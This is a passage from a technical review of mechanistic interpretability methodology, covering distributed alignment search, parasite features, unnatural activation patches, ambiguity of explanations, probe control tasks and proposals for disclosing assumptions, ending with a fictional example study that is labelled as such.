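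MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space don't affect later layers. Activations can still differ between inputs along those dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction that records whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched the MLP neurons in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after that layer. A successful patch would make the model prefer the wrong name. The test sentences used new names and templates.

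| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

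A fall of 100 per cent means that the two names tie on average. In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching every neuron at once slightly increases the model's preference for the right answer. In the residual stream, where the disconnected part is whatever the three main name mover heads do not read, removing it hardly changes the effect.

Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP result could have another explanation, in which the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the name's position and normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. They consider this unlikely, because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

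They also found such directions for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They showed that such patches are closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact with a simple change to one layer's weights. This may explain why ROME can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

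Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why the activations that matter should have no component in the directions that the next layer ignores. Even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, so the presence of that part is not in itself a sign that something is wrong.

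One example is a small network, designed by Makelov and colleagues, that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant because its value is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), which also produces 5.

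Makelov and colleagues regard only the third unit as the real route. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output only to 1.8, so the real route would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part.

This result depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to length 1 before patching. Makelov and colleagues rescale it. Wu and colleagues do not, and they say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. In this network, however, rescaling brings the output back to exactly 5, and it does the same for the diagonal. Both routes therefore pass the test with rescaling and fail it without, so the test does not distinguish them here. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two routes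 swap roles.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They interpret the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure, and object that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so changing one of them alone will seldom switch the answer. The results in the reply partly support this. In layer 8, where the position signal mostly appears, every attention head scored 0 per cent on its own, and the two S-inhibition heads together scored less than 20 per cent. If such low scores meant that a component was irrelevant, the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified would count as irrelevant too.

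The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction then only has to make the network give the source's answer, a trivial algorithm that any network matches. Both groups found the position signal in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues measured an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70 per cent.

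### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues accept that using directions the network ignores is not a fault in itself. They are concerned with a broader problem, in which a featurizer links two directions that the network keeps separate:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. All inputs with the property lie above a threshold δ_disc, and all others lie below −δ_disc.
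- A steering direction controls an output. Moving the activations above δ_steer produces one behaviour, and moving them below −δ_steer produces the other.

A parasite feature lets a featurizer use one direction to move activations along another, although the two are causally independent in the network. Suppose we copy a language model and add one neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. If we choose a feature at 45 degrees between this neuron and a direction that controls verb number, we could make the verb plural by patching in the feature's value from a sentence with a feminine subject.

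Makelov and colleagues describe special cases of this, in which the discriminative direction affects nothing and the steering direction is normally inactive. In general, the network may use the discriminative direction for some other purpose, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such features exist for invertible linear featurizers under certain conditions. For a single feature, an interchange intervention with any such featurizer has the form

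h′ = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base)) w.

The patch reads the difference between source and base along r and writes it along w. A rotation requires r and w to be the same direction, but other linear maps only require r·w = 1, so the patch can read along the discriminative direction and write along the steering direction with as much amplification as necessary.

The amplification must be strong enough for every swap between the two classes to cross the steering threshold, and weak enough for no swap within a class to cross it. A suitable value exists if

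gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

Here gap is the smallest distance from any ordinary state to a steering threshold, max is the greatest distance of an ordinary state from 0 along the steering direction, and spread is the greatest distance between two states of the same class along the discriminative direction. The steering and discriminative directions must also not be parallel.

For example, suppose one class lies between 0.9 and 1.1 along the discriminative direction, and the other between −1.1 and −0.9. Along the steering direction, all states lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the thresholds are at −1 and 1. The left side of the condition is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the right side is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, so any amplification between these two values works. With an amplification of 2, a swap between classes moves a state by at least 3.6 along the steering direction, far past the threshold.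 A swap within a class moves it by at most 0.4, so it stays between −0.6 and 0.6 and doesn't cross either threshold.

Rotations need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify. The patch used in the proof is along a direction halfway between the two directions, so it moves the state along the steering direction by only half the combined differences. The proof requires δ_disc to be greater than max + δ_steer, and the spreads along the two directions to total less than twice the gap. The example fails the first condition because 0.9 is less than 1.2. The halfway patch would move the state by about 1, which may not be enough to cross the threshold.

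Both theorems also need the network's original answers to agree with the algorithm's, a condition missing from the list of assumptions. Without it the match is incomplete, because for swaps within a class the proofs show only that the network keeps its original answer. The condition holds for addition when the network gets the sums right, but it fails for a rule that links gender to verb number, because no patch can change the answer when base and source are the same input.

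### Gender, verb number and the carried one

The main experiments used featurizers only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each featurizer rotated the whole layer and then applied an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. The researcher patched the first of the two.

In the first experiment, the proposed algorithm gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Sutter and colleagues trained the featurizers for Pythia-1B on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. Patching the learned feature at the end of the subject strongly shifted the probabilities of singular and plural verbs as the false rule predicts. Plain rotations had a weaker but not negligible effect.

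Results in two other models suggest that avoiding the extra linear step isn't always enough. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible featurizer at its best layer made the target kind of verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other kind, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both made it about 12 times more likely. The rotation may therefore have found a parasite feature in GPT-2 medium, though Sutter and colleagues leave this open.

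The second experiment looked for the carry in two-digit addition, a variable proposed by the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Rotations had found no convincing match for it in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching the carry between a sum that carries a one and a sum that does not should change the answer by 10. With the more flexible featurizer, Llama's answers usually matched the algorithm's predictions, most closely at layer 20. A researcher could easily have reported that the featurizer had discovered a carry variable that rotations had missed.

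Three further tests count against that conclusion. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace from the layer, Llama got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent normally. When they removed random subspaces of the same size, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent, with a variation of 0.13 points. The learned subspace may therefore matter slightly more than a random one, but if it held the model's only record of the carry, removing it should have caused many more errors.

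They then trained featurizers to make the same property, whether a sum carries, change the answer by amounts other than 10. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent. It is implausible that the model adds 7 to its answer when it carries a one. If the method finds a feature that does this as easily as one that adds 10, its success with 10 is only weak evidence of how the model adds.

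In the remaining test, Sutter and colleagues mapped the two-dimensional feature space by moving the activations for random test prompts to points all over this plane and recording how the output changed. In both experiments, the original prompts formed two clusters separated along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the perpendicular diagonal, so the two classes did not naturally differ in the direction that changed the output.

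They compared this with ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the number of the subject should control the number of the verb. Prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs. The same direction could separate the inputs and steer the output, so the perpendicular pattern is not just a product of the featurizer or the plot.

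### How firm the diagnosis is

Sutter and colleagues do not define causal independence exactly. They suggest that, in general, two directions are causally independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one does not affect the threshold on the other. They consider neither condition necessary. The case against the gender feature is very strong because we know the rule is false, but the case against the carry feature is less direct because carrying is relevant to the tens digit.

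Removing the subspace is also inconclusive, because language models can compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2 does with its backup name mover heads. Llama may represent the carry elsewhere or non-linearly. The results cast doubt on this particular feature but do not show how the model handles carrying.

An experiment suggests that parasite features also occur in sentiment tasks, not only in grammar and arithmetic. Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The featurizer learned to make the subject's topic control the classification, with entertainment standing for "positive" and food for "negative". On new words, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the target label over the other by about 37. Swaps within the same topic also shifted the odds, by a factor of about 4, so the control was imprecise.

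### When patched activations are unnatural

A patch can also mislead by putting the network into a state it never normally reaches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that this is almost unavoidable when researchers patch individual coordinates. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Patching is guaranteed to stay inside a convex region of natural states only if the region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

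They also measured the effect in language models. Three methods produced sets of states that differed from natural sets more than natural sets differed from each other: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching with DAS.

Grant and colleagues do not conclude that all these methods are unreliable. An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if whatever is unnatural about it has no effect on later layers. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a feature, replacing 0.9 with 0.2 does not change the output, even if 0.2 never occurs together with the other features of that input.

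The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural states but affect the output after a patch. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and classifies a state as A if the sum of three units is positive:

- ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of the three units. A common way to turn a B state into an A state is to add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B state, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network classifies the result as A, but only because the third unit is now active, which never happens on a natural state. If we move the patched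 state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are 0 and the network no longer classifies it as A.

The damage may also appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network. The patched state counts as A while the signal is weak but becomes C once the signal exceeds 0.75. A natural state would become C only above 1. A test set with only weak signals would not reveal this difference.

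Whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on what the experiment is meant to show. It may not matter which units are involved if the goal is only to learn whether a direction can control the output, but it does matter if the goal is to describe the network's normal mechanism.

One way to reduce the problem is to train the featurizer to keep patched states close to natural ones. For each intervention, Grant and colleagues average natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values expected after the patch, then penalise the featurizer if the patched state is far from this average. In the Alpaca experiment on prices, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without lowering IIA. On artificial data, they replaced the usual DAS objective with a modified penalty, and the learned features also transferred better to classes not used in training.

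They acknowledge that staying closer to natural states makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out. They also have no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Parasite features may be especially hard to catch this way, because a patch along an active steering direction can produce a state that the network often reaches on other inputs.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

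Even if every patch produced a natural state, more than one explanation might fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability identify only one explanation of a network. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

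They tested the two main strategies in the field. Some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Others start with an algorithm and search for it in the network, as DAS does. Neither strategy led to a unique result:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.
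- Several algorithms matched the network with an IIA of 100 per cent.
- A single algorithm matched it perfectly in several places.

The search for matches in the "exclusive or" network covered only two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly in multiple places. Rotations did not cause this ambiguity, because the search used groups of whole neurons. In the network that compares two bits, interventions on plain units did distinguish the first-bit algorithm from the equality algorithm, but the "exclusive or" result shows that we can't rely on such interventions to tell algorithms apart.

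Even in a simple circuit, the same neurons can have two interpretations. Suppose one unit is 1 when p is true and q is false, and another is 1 when q is true and p is false. If we read 1 as "true", the units compute "p and not q" and "q and not p", and the output is true if either is true. If we read 0 as "true" instead, they compute "if p then q" and "if q then p", and the output is true unless both are true. The two descriptions use different gates only because they label the units' values differently. Other ambiguities are more serious because the rival explanations place a variable in different neurons, and so imply different causal paths through the network.

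Small logical functions are also easy to match. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A realistic task would test each candidate explanation more rigorously, but a larger network would also have far more places to look for a match. The experiments show that a perfect score does not guarantee a unique explanation, but they do not show how many rival explanations to expect in a language model.

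Méloux and colleagues do not require an explanation to be unique. It may be enough for an explanation to predict the network's behaviour or help us control it, and several explanations could do that equally well. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses needs stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence.

Wu and colleagues had already taken a relaxed view of such ambiguity. They pointed out that computing x − x + x copies x in two different ways, so we can describe the copying in more than one way. They regard this as part of causal abstraction and connect it with the fact that linear algebra has no preferred set of axes.

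Parasite features could make a match between an algorithm and a network spurious even if only one featurizer in the chosen class produced that match.

### What a high score under a linear map establishes

If a linear featurizer has a high IIA on new inputs, the directions it reads contain information that distinguishes the variable's values, and the directions it writes can control the output as the algorithm predicts. A randomly guessed algorithm would not usually reach such a high IIA, and this degree of control may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network. But the featurizer itself connects what it reads to what it writes, and IIA cannot show whether the network makes the same connection without an intervention.

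Makelov and colleagues found evidence for the connection for the name-position direction in GPT-2's residual stream. They calculated the direction that would most strongly shift the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write along the DAS direction. The network therefore produces the signal and reads it along nearly the same direction, which the success of the patch alone could not have shown.

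## Restricting the class of maps and reporting the choice

Makelov and colleagues could defend the name-position direction because they checked which model components write to it and which read from it. Few studies go that far, but any study can at least report which featurizers it searched, why it searched no others, and how well the same search performs on a control where there should be nothing to find.

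### Featurizer classes in order of power

Several other classes fit between the single neurons, rotations and reversible networks (RevNets) that Sutter and colleagues compared.

| Featurizer class | What training can adjust | What a study assumes by stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets of neurons | Which neurons belong to which variable | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Rotations | The directions of the features, which stay perpendicular | Each variable has its own linear subspace, perpendicular to the others |
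| Rotation plus a linear map on a few coordinates | Also the angles and scales of those few features | Linear subspaces, a few of which may lean towards each other |
| All invertible linear maps | The angles and scales of all features | Linear subspaces at any angle |
| Small invertible networks | Also some bending of the features | A mildly non-linear encoding |
| Large invertible networks | Almost everything | Almost nothing |

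For a one-dimensional variable, a rotation plus a linear map on two coordinates is as powerful as the class of all invertible linear maps. Patching such a variable with an invertible linear map means reading along one direction and writing along another. Any two directions lie in a common plane, and the rotation can align that plane with the two coordinates. The larger class helps only when a variable has several dimensions or the study patches several variables.

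The number of free parameters in a class of maps is a poor guide to what the class can do. In a layer of 768 units, a patch along one direction depends on 767 free parameters with a rotation and 1,534 with an invertible linear map. The linear map only doubles the count, but it allows the patch to read one property and write another, as the parasite feature for gender and verb number did. The angle between the reading and writing directions is a better guide, and it is 0 for every rotation. At any angle, the patch moves the state along the reading direction by the full difference between source and base. If the angle isn't 0, the patch also moves the state perpendicular to the reading direction. At 45 degrees the two movements are equally large, and the perpendicular one grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

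The classes in the table are not all nested. A single RevNet layer computes a′ = a + F(b), so it cannot swap the two halves of the activations, which an orthogonal matrix can do. A small RevNet may therefore score below a rotation even if the encoding is non-linear. Putting a trainable rotation in front of the RevNet would fix this.

The number of dimensions per variable matters as much as the type of map, since patching the whole layer just copies the source's state.

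### Control tasks

Researchers had faced the same problem with probes, the classifiers they train to read a variable from activations. In 2019 and 2020, several groups proposed ways to avoid attributing to a network what the probe had learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each probe a second, meaningless task. The real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

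| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, which its much greater ability to memorise could easily explain.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a featurizer on the network's answers, so a control for it has to change the answers. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) does this by replacing target words such as "he" and "she" with unrelated ones such as "dog" and "give". In the largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters), DAS shifted the log odds by 9.95 on the real tasks, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe's direction. But DAS had a selectivity of 2.48, compared with 3.79 for the probe. The probe's selectivity can exceed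 its effect on the real tasks because its effect on the control can be negative. DAS was less selective than the probe in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

This control tests how easily a featurizer can link a real distinction to an output that the network would never link it to. Parasite features also work by making this kind of link. The control does not test memorising, because the sentences still fall into the same two classes.

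A study can also limit what the featurizer learns from. The simplest label-based method in *CausalGym* takes the difference between the two classes' average activations, without using the model's output. In the same model, its effect was only 2.91, but its selectivity was 2.85, slightly better than DAS's.

Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The best solution to such a task is a probe that only memorises, so the task reveals little about a probe that generalises too freely. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74 per cent on random tags. That result would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

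A control works best when it targets a shortcut that the method could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could do fairly well from a state's position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control.

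### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, suggested reporting a range of probes. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep those that no other probe beats on both. These form a frontier, and the area under it (the hypervolume) summarises the accuracy a representation offers across levels of complexity. The area is only defined if complexity has an upper limit.

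They measured a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses. They also used the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which reflects how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs. To measure the complexity of any kind of probe, they shuffled the training labels and recorded how many the probe could still fit.

Judging representations by very simple probes alone gave absurd results. The best representation for them was a one-hot encoding, which only identifies each word, because most words have one usual part of speech. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary gave 86 per cent accuracy in English. On the harder task of recovering the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for word vectors that ignore context and 0.32 for the one-hot encoding.

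For featurizers, the accuracy would be interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Sutter and colleagues have already plotted for RevNets of different widths and depths. The number of dimensions per variable can replace rank. To measure memorising, a researcher can train the featurizer on interventions with random target answers and count how many it fits. The lesson about easy tasks also applies, since a flexible featurizer can easily reach high IIA on an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable.

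### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of by accuracy. If the activations have a clear structure, a probe can learn it quickly and the message is short.

In the version that is easier to use, the online code, the sender divides the data into blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and use its predictions to compress the next block:

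code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels and the first ten cost 10 bits. If a probe trained on those ten gives each later label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 cost 0.15 bits each and the total is about 24 bits. A probe that guesses until it has seen 50 labels, and then does equally well, needs about 58.

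The other version, the variational code, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to correct its errors. Describing the weights takes few bits if they can stay close to a distribution fixed in advance.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). The online code was nevertheless longer for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits). Code length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, whereas accuracy ranked them incorrectly in eight.

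To apply this method to a featurizer, we would use the algorithm's outputs under a series of interventions as the labels and take the probabilities from the patched network. A featurizer that needs a million interventions before it works would have a long code even if its final IIA were perfect. The method would still miss some false matches. For example, the sign flip that makes the two-bit network match the equality algorithm is a very simple rule, so its code could be short.

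### Why the debate ended without a rule

Part of the disagreement was about what a probe is for. The most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argued. But under a weak assumption the hidden states contain all the information in the sentence, so this estimate is the same for any representation that loses nothing. The theorem about featurizers relies on a very similar fact. To find out what the network can easily use, researchers have to choose limits on the probe.

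The measures can also rank the same layers differently. On part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in ELMo's second layer (31.4 against 26.0), although accuracy was slightly higher in the first. Voita and Titov found a shorter code in the first layer with the same model and data. Each measure also requires a further choice, such as the random task or the distribution over weights. Pimentel and colleagues call complexity "a very open problem" and note that some measures describe what a class of probes could fit, while others describe what training tends to find.

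Meanwhile, researchers were losing confidence in probing itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed evidence that a probe can find a property that the network doesn't use. For example, probes could recover a property from a model even when that property had been constant throughout the model's training data. Many researchers turned to interventions instead, but trained featurizers then raised the old question again.

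The measures remain in use. Barez and colleagues recommend selectivity as a baseline for probes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description length. Both can show that a particular score means little, but neither determines how complex a map researchers should allow.

### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 concentrate on what authors should tell their readers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take their model from econometrics, where authors are expected to state the assumptions that turn their data into evidence of a cause. They ask authors to do five things:

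1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions fail.

The first audit covered ten hand-picked papers, coded by one person. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. Two people then coded the titles and abstracts of a second sample of 30 papers. They also found no dedicated section, and counted 19 to 26 papers that relied on a score in this way, depending on how they settled disagreements.

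The zero out of 30 means little, because nobody expects an abstract to have a section on assumptions. Some of the coding of the ten full papers is also debatable. For example, Lin and Liu code the paper by Wang and colleagues as having no test that could have refuted its circuit, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show the circuit was incomplete, and found some.

Lin and Liu list two assumptions for causal abstraction: that the match survives intervention, and that gradient descent finds real matches rather than artefacts. The list needs a third assumption, about the featurizer class, because a perfect match is guaranteed if that class is unrestricted.

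Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want each claim to specify an estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the interventions allowed, and an equivalence class (the set of explanations the evidence cannot distinguish). In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, a patching experiment shows one way to change a behaviour, and the researchers then describe it as "the" circuit for that behaviour.

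In the non-linear representation dilemma, unrestricted featurizers put every algorithm for the task in the same equivalence class. In the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm, rotations distinguished the two candidate algorithms, but RevNets did not. Joshi and colleagues add that the precision needed depends on the purpose. Finding the subspace that contains a concept may be enough for steering, but editing one item of knowledge requires separating it from everything else in that subspace.

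### Finding where an abstraction holds

*Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a method for investigating an intermediate IIA. The method takes the inputs that the network gets right and links two of them if patching works in both directions. It then looks for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the bucket.

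In one test, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". DAS found a partial match for the final answer in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. For nearly all inputs in the main bucket, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was o₃. The researchers concluded that their algorithm needed a separate variable for "o₁ and o₂". Repeating the procedure on that variable revealed o₁. Together, the results supported "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" over "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which always gives the same answers.

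In another test, Gemma-2-2B had to recall who did what from a list of ten short statements. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were linked, but in most of the main bucket's inputs the relevant statement was in one of the first three positions or the last. When a classifier based on sparse autoencoder features chose new inputs for the bucket, IIA among them was 98 per cent.

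A high score within a bucket can still be trivial. For the language spoken in a city, Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent within a bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones. Patching "English" into an English-speaking city should change nothing, so a featurizer with no effect would also pass. *Bucketing the Good Apples* rightly treats this result as a failure of the featurizer, but a study that reported only the 98 per cent would mislead readers. Bucketing also doesn't protect against an overly flexible featurizer, which would put every input in one perfect bucket.

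### Constraints from linguistic theory

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) proposes taking the restrictions from linguistics. It would allow only featurizers whose subspaces fit known linguistic rules, test each rule by intervention, and measure how localised its representation is. In Turkish, for example, the ending "-da" becomes "-ta" after the "p" of "kitap" (book), which gives "kitapta". Switching the corresponding feature on or off should change the form of the word as the rule predicts if the model encodes the rule, and have no effect otherwise.

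This proposal restricts the algorithms more clearly than the featurizers. A linguist can say which variables a model of Turkish might need, but not whether a network would store them along straight directions. A flexible enough featurizer could match an absurd rule as easily as a well-established one. The proposal still reduces the number of algorithms a researcher can try before one happens to fit, and it gives reasons for the choice that do not depend on the score.

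### Objections to fixing a class

The most serious objection is that a fixed class can hide real structure. Rotations scored 0 per cent on the smallest recurrent networks that stored sequences in onion form, so researchers who tested only rotations would have concluded that the networks did not store the symbols separately. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar worry, which they call a streetlight effect, about requiring explanations to respect symmetries people find natural. The onion study suggests that researchers can partly address the problem by adding a specific non-linear code with few adjustable parts when they have a reason to expect one, though this only helps if somebody thinks of the right code.

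A LessWrong post, *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, objects that the choice of variables comes before any of this and that no formal method can validate it. The Othello models partly support this objection, since their representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers described each piece as "mine" or "theirs". Disclosure cannot remove the need for judgement, but a list of the variables that failed would show readers how much researchers searched before finding one that worked.

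Lin and Liu anticipate that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. They want reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out to be false. A paper could satisfy a checklist by stating that "the featurizer was linear" without reporting what the same search finds in an untrained network.

### A report for one imagined study

Suppose researchers study a language model that can determine whether a price lies between two limits. Their algorithm checks each limit separately and outputs "yes" if both checks succeed. A rival algorithm computes the midpoint of the limits and checks whether the price is close enough to it. The study and its numbers are fictional. The last column shows which items come from a published proposal and which follow from findings in earlier sections.

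| Item | What the researchers report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Causal: the model makes two separate checks | Proposed by Lin and Liu |
| Class and size of map | Rotations of all 4,096 activations at layer 15, last token; chosen before the experiment because later layers can read linear features easily | Follows from the theorem |
| Feature dimensions | 8 per check; results for 1, 2, 4 and 16 in an appendix | Follows from the hierarchical equality results |
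| Tuning | Three learning rates, five seeds and 50,000 interventions for every featurizer and both algorithms | Follows from the Pythia experiments, where scores could jump late in training |
| Random-network baseline | The same search on an untrained copy of the model | Proposed for probes, as Belinkov describes |
| Control answers | Patches should produce "dog" or "give"; the rotation scores 58 | Proposed in *CausalGym* |
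| Several complexities | Five classes, from neurons to a large RevNet | Proposed for probes by Pimentel and colleagues |
| Rival algorithm | The midpoint algorithm, with the same dimensions | Follows from the networks with a known algorithm |
| Shifted test set | Trained on dollars, tested on Turkish lira | Follows from the test with new names |
| Ablation check | Removing the 16 dimensions cuts the model's accuracy from 97 to 68; random subspaces of that size leave it at 97 | Follows from the work on parasite features |
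| Range of inputs | Fails mainly when the price equals a limit | Proposed in *Bucketing the Good Apples* |
| Evidence against | The claim fails if the rival or the untrained model scores within 10 points | Proposed by Lin and Liu |

The researchers also report IIA as a percentage for each class. Half of the test patches should change the answer, so a featurizer that does nothing scores 50%.

| Featurizer | Two checks, dollars | Two checks, lira | Two checks, untrained model | Midpoint, dollars |
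|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets of neurons | 62 | 59 | 50 | 54 |
| Rotation | 90 | 82 | 54 | 61 |
| Any invertible linear map | 93 | 81 | 60 | 78 |
| RevNet, 1 layer | 94 | 83 | 71 | 86 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | 99 | 80 | 98 | 99 |

The rotation's score of 90 is good evidence for the proposed algorithm because the same search reaches only 54 on the untrained model and 61 for the rival algorithm. The large RevNet scores 98 or 99 in all three cases, so its higher score adds no evidence. Moving from rotations to all linear maps gains 3 points for the proposed algorithm but 17 for the rival, which suggests that the extra freedom mostly helps the featurizer fit whatever algorithm it is given. The score drops to 82 on lira, so the features may partly depend on the currency.

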